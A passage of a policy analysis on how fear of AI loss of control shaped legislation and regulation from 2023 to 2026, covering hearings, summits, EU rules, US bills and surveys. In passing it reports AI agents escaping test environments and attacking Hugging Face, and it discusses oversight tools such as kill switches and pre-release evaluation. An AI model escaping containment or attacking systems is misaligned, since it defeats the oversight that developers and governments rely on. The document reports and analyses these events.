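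The waiting period could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days each time would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The agreement between the two calculations does not make them much more reliable, because both use the same forecasting model of a process nobody has seen.

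Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this was far too little. He had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland, too, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can make it safe.

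Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, the delay and the waiting period together would gain little more than a month. But he never suggested that Anthropic could gain a year or two alone, and the second and third steps of his plan depend on governments.

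## How changes in concern affected policy

Laboratories that say they can't slow down alone need governments to act. Governments have so far acted in two bursts, in 2023 and 2026, in response to worry about losing control of AI. In between, several of them dropped or weakened measures they had begun, although polls show little lasting fall in public concern. By December 2026 the European Union had binding rules for the most capable models and a few American states had narrower ones, but Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier laboratories.

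### Two ideas about political attention

Political scientists use the term focusing event for something that suddenly pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. John Kingdon popularized the term in the 1980s, and Thomas Birkland later limited it to sudden, fairly rare events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The event must also do harm, or reveal that worse harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group of people. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Events like these mainly help people who already have a proposal, because politicians want to respond before attention moves on.

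The economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle in 1972, when Americans had recently become excited about the environment. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then something alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem. Their enthusiasm fades once they realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay, and their attention moves to other issues. But government agencies and programmes set up during the excitement often survive, and public attention can return to the problem later.

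If focusing events drive AI policy, governments will probably act after particular incidents and do little between them. If Downs was right, the public will probably lose interest once it learns that action is expensive, even as the danger grows.

ChatGPT fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly. Its release was sudden and everyone heard about it at once, but it did no obvious damage, and it suggested different future harms to different people. A politician who tried it might have thought of lost jobs, forged speeches or machines that nobody could control. After an oil spill, people can see the need for action in the dead birds. In 2023 the case for action rested instead on Hinton's resignation and the two open letters.

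### 2023: from alarm to action

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Blumenthal opened with a recording of an imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He later quoted Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear.

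Altman did bring up loss of control elsewhere in the hearing. He proposed an agency to license the most capable models, and his example of a dangerous ability was a model being able to copy itself and escape "into the wild". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, treats OpenAI's support for licensing as typical of the mood that year. Congress did not create the agency. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* cites a Brennan Center for Justice count of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, none of which became law.

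The White House moved faster because it didn't need Congress. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to test their models before release, with outside participation. They promised to examine dangers including a model's ability to "self-replicate", but there was no penalty for breaking the promises. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that used a Korean War-era law to make companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a potentially dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception.

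Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed's account documents a link between fear and policy, but probably a minor one, since officials had been working on Biden's executive order on AI for months. Much of the order also continued earlier work on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, and a 2020 law had already required a federal agency to write a framework for managing AI's risks.

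Alarm changed policy most clearly in Britain. In March 2023 the government published a plan for light regulation that gave little space to catastrophic risks. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and his office's statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced a global summit on AI safety. He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned that April against a race to "God-like AI", to lead a new government task force. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess such risks in public debate, notes that the question of existential risk had reached "surprising tables", including those in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

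The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They listed deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible causes. The summit's longer-lasting results were the International AI Safety Report, which the participants commissioned from Bengio, and the British institute that later tested Claude.

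The European Union had started much earlier, when the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposed rules depended on what people used a system for, such as hiring or policing. A model with many uses was hard to fit into this scheme, and member states had begun discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release. On 6 December 2022, six days after the release, they adopted a common position that left the detailed requirements for general-purpose AI until later.

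ChatGPT made those details urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added specific duties for the makers of general-purpose models. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the extinction statement aloud to the Parliament. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups, but negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached that December. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. Its preamble repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" in explaining systemic risks.

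| Policy in 2023 | Already under way before ChatGPT | Best evidence that fear of losing control mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing | No | Altman's example of a model that escapes |
| White House commitments and executive order | Work on discrimination, privacy and risk management | Tests for self-copying; a definition that mentions evading human control |
| Bletchley summit | No | Downing Street's mention of existential threats two weeks before the announcement |
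| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, but without detail | Von der Leyen's speech; the phrase from Bletchley in the law's preamble |

Concern about loss of control influenced the wording of these documents, but the policies might have gone ahead without it. Each also covered misuse, and all but the summit covered ordinary harms at length.

### 2024 and 2025: the retreat

California came close to enacting the strictest American AI law, SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the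 amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because a small model in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous than a large one that did nothing critical. This objection was reasonable for a law about ordinary harms, but weaker for one about models powerful enough to escape control, because the first such models were likely to be expensive. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills around the same time, including some on deepfakes.

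Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The following month France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit, called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and French President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, although it contained much less about catastrophic risk than the one from Bletchley. CSIS describes a general turn in international meetings towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

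General concern about AI among Americans hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Fear of extinction dipped but had mostly recovered by the summer of 2025, while policy had not shifted back. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, so the repeal followed from an election in which few people based their vote on AI.

Concern therefore seems to have lost influence more than it declined. Politicians had little to fear from voters who were worried about AI but named other problems as more important. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek also released a model close to the best American ones, which made it easier to argue that any restraint would help China. This resembles the stage in Downs's theory at which people realize what they would have to give up to solve a problem. His theory is about the public, but public attention to AI had never been high enough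 to fall very far, and it was mainly politicians and officials who went through the cycle.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction are poor at keeping people mobilized, because most people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that try to influence public opinion on such issues, so they know the practical problem well but also have a professional interest in the answer.

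The retreat was also incomplete. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Two months later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The catastrophic risks they have to address include a model evading its developer's control. New York passed a similar law, sponsored by Alex Bores, at the end of the year. The European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, and the code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Some of the most explicit official texts on losing control of AI date from this period, when leaders seldom talked about it.

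The deadlock in Washington continued. Tech Policy Press's *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Congress passed a defence act with provisions on how the military assesses AI, but broader online safety bills ran into disputes over whether federal law should override state law.

### 2026: incidents bring the issue back

The second burst of activity began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a federal AI bill that overrode state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and according to LawAI, a legal research institute, she wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her. This is unusually direct evidence that alarm about AI affected legislation, but the alarm was about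 hacking, which can happen without anyone losing control of AI.

The White House also changed its stance. Cameron (2026) reported on 2 June, in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, that Trump's order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that, around the same time, Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as workforce training. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this was only seven weeks after the draft.

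OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. The break-in helped the bill's supporters, as Birkland's theory predicts, though it can't have produced the bill, which had been in negotiation for months. The break-in fits his definition much better than ChatGPT does, because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim and pointed to worse harm to come. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

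After the warnings from OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff in September, Blumenthal and Hawley, who had questioned Altman in 2023, demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts". Two other legislators promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" that a human could activate. Solender observes that members of Congress now cooperate across party lines mostly in crises, as they did on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

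This crisis didn't produce a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson let members leave for a six-week recess that lasted until after the election, and warned against smothering American innovation. Trump wrote on 14 September that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX".

#### The argument about China

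On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's main reason for rejecting a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Bessent's reply is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for tools that would let several countries slow down together, and he did not explain why those would be impossible. His position also assumes that winning the race is worthwhile, but it would be worth little if neither country could control the system it built.

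The administration's actions were less dismissive than its language. Eight days after Bessent's remark, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the administration would discuss those risks with China in talks that weekend. By November the two countries were planning a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel is far from an agreement to slow down, but planning one suggests that both governments considered the danger real.

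Trump signed an order on 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The White House was tightening its supervision of AI while mocking the alarm that the heads of laboratories had voiced for years as they competed.

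#### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although doing so had been the main aim of Obernolte's original effort.

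| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Republican support | None formally | None | Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards, liability and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

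According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the July version of her bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. Ideas from 2023 had evidently survived the retreat, as Downs would have expected.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with loss of control. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a company's own test. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time if AI progresses as fast as the bill's supporters fear.

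None of these proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.

#### Europe and the Paris Call

The European Union wrote its rules for general-purpose AI models largely in response to ChatGPT, and its powers to enforce them are already in force. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments. These investigations would be the first real test of the rules.

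On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose rivalry was the main obstacle to agreement, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. France led this appeal for safety less than two years after hosting the summit that turned towards opportunity.

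### What national security professionals think

The views of people who work on national security carry special weight in arguments about China. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 of these people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Of those surveyed, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

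Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. Yet most put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%, and only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Many must therefore have been imagining a limited or reversible loss of control, rather than the kind that the International AI Safety Report defines.

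When respondents were asked to name the three main threats that AI posed to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included humans gradually ceding their agency to AI. 38% wanted to balance speed and safety, while 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. By contrast, the Pentagon clearly favoured speed in its strategy of January 2026, declaring that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

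Among the 56 survey respondents who gave usable answers to both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit. About 9 put both in the same range, so they may not have thought the risk exceeded the limit. The report's foreword calls the combined group "a majority of respondents", but these 34 people were under a third of the survey's 111 respondents.

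The survey has other weaknesses. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and to people whom participants suggested, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. It conducted the survey with the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues disclose the support and the sampling problems, which don't make the answers false but are a reason to treat summaries of the survey with care. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), for example, Tkeshelashvili says respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control, which overstates a median of 33%.

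The professionals answered after the Mythos announcement but before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't explain their answers. Many already took loss of control seriously, but they said the government had no framework for deciding how to respond to a warning sign.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The same article objects on grounds of fairness that the people who decide which danger matters most tend to live in rich countries, while people elsewhere already suffer from disinformation.

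In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether hearing about existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

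Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, it also raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of what would be expected if attention to one danger crowded out the other. Every group, including people who had just read about existential threats, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

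One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, enough for a few to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points.

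This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the critics worried mainly about politicians, journalists and funders, who, unlike survey respondents, have to divide limited time and money between issues. A minister who spends two days on rogue AI can't spend them on discrimination. The Bletchley summit supports the critics, since its agenda concentrated on frontier models and more than 100 civil society groups and individuals complained that it had neglected people already affected by AI.

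Policy offers little evidence that concern about existential risk crowded out attention to present harms. Biden's executive order on AI covered workers, privacy and civil rights at length, and the EU kept its rules on hiring and policing when it added rules on powerful models. In California, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI failed while bills on deepfakes passed.

### Do the warnings help the largest companies?

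Another objection is that fear of losing control of AI lets big companies shape rules in their favour, which economists call regulatory capture. OpenAI could afford a licence that costs millions of dollars, but the expense might put a start-up out of business. If officials also rely on the leading companies to explain what is dangerous, those companies can recommend tests that their own products pass.

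There is some evidence that AI companies influenced the policies meant to govern them. Sam Altman called for government licensing of AI in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. The White House commitments that year and the accord of September 2026 were both voluntary, so companies helped decide what they would have to do. In the national security survey, many respondents complained that the government lacked the technical experts to check the industry's claims. One wrote that this let companies "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest".

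Trump indirectly defended the companies in his post about the hoax by asking whether the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Companies have called for regulation that hurt their rivals more than it hurt them. Philip Morris, for example, supported the American tobacco law of 2009, which critics nicknamed the Marlboro Protection Act because advertising restrictions favour the best-known brand.

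The companies' response to actual bills fits less well with the idea that they wanted regulation to protect them from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI also resisted mandatory audits in several states. In 2025 Greg Brockman helped to fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. The thresholds also exclude almost all small developers, who cannot afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. However, a new company that caught up would face the same obligations as the established ones.

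Regulatory capture is therefore more likely to produce weak rules than strict ones that drive out competitors. The risk differs among the three proposals in Congress. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, outside organizations would evaluate the models, and companies might favour lenient evaluators if they could choose among them. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government evaluators, but the government would first have to compete with the companies being inspected to hire people who understand frontier models.
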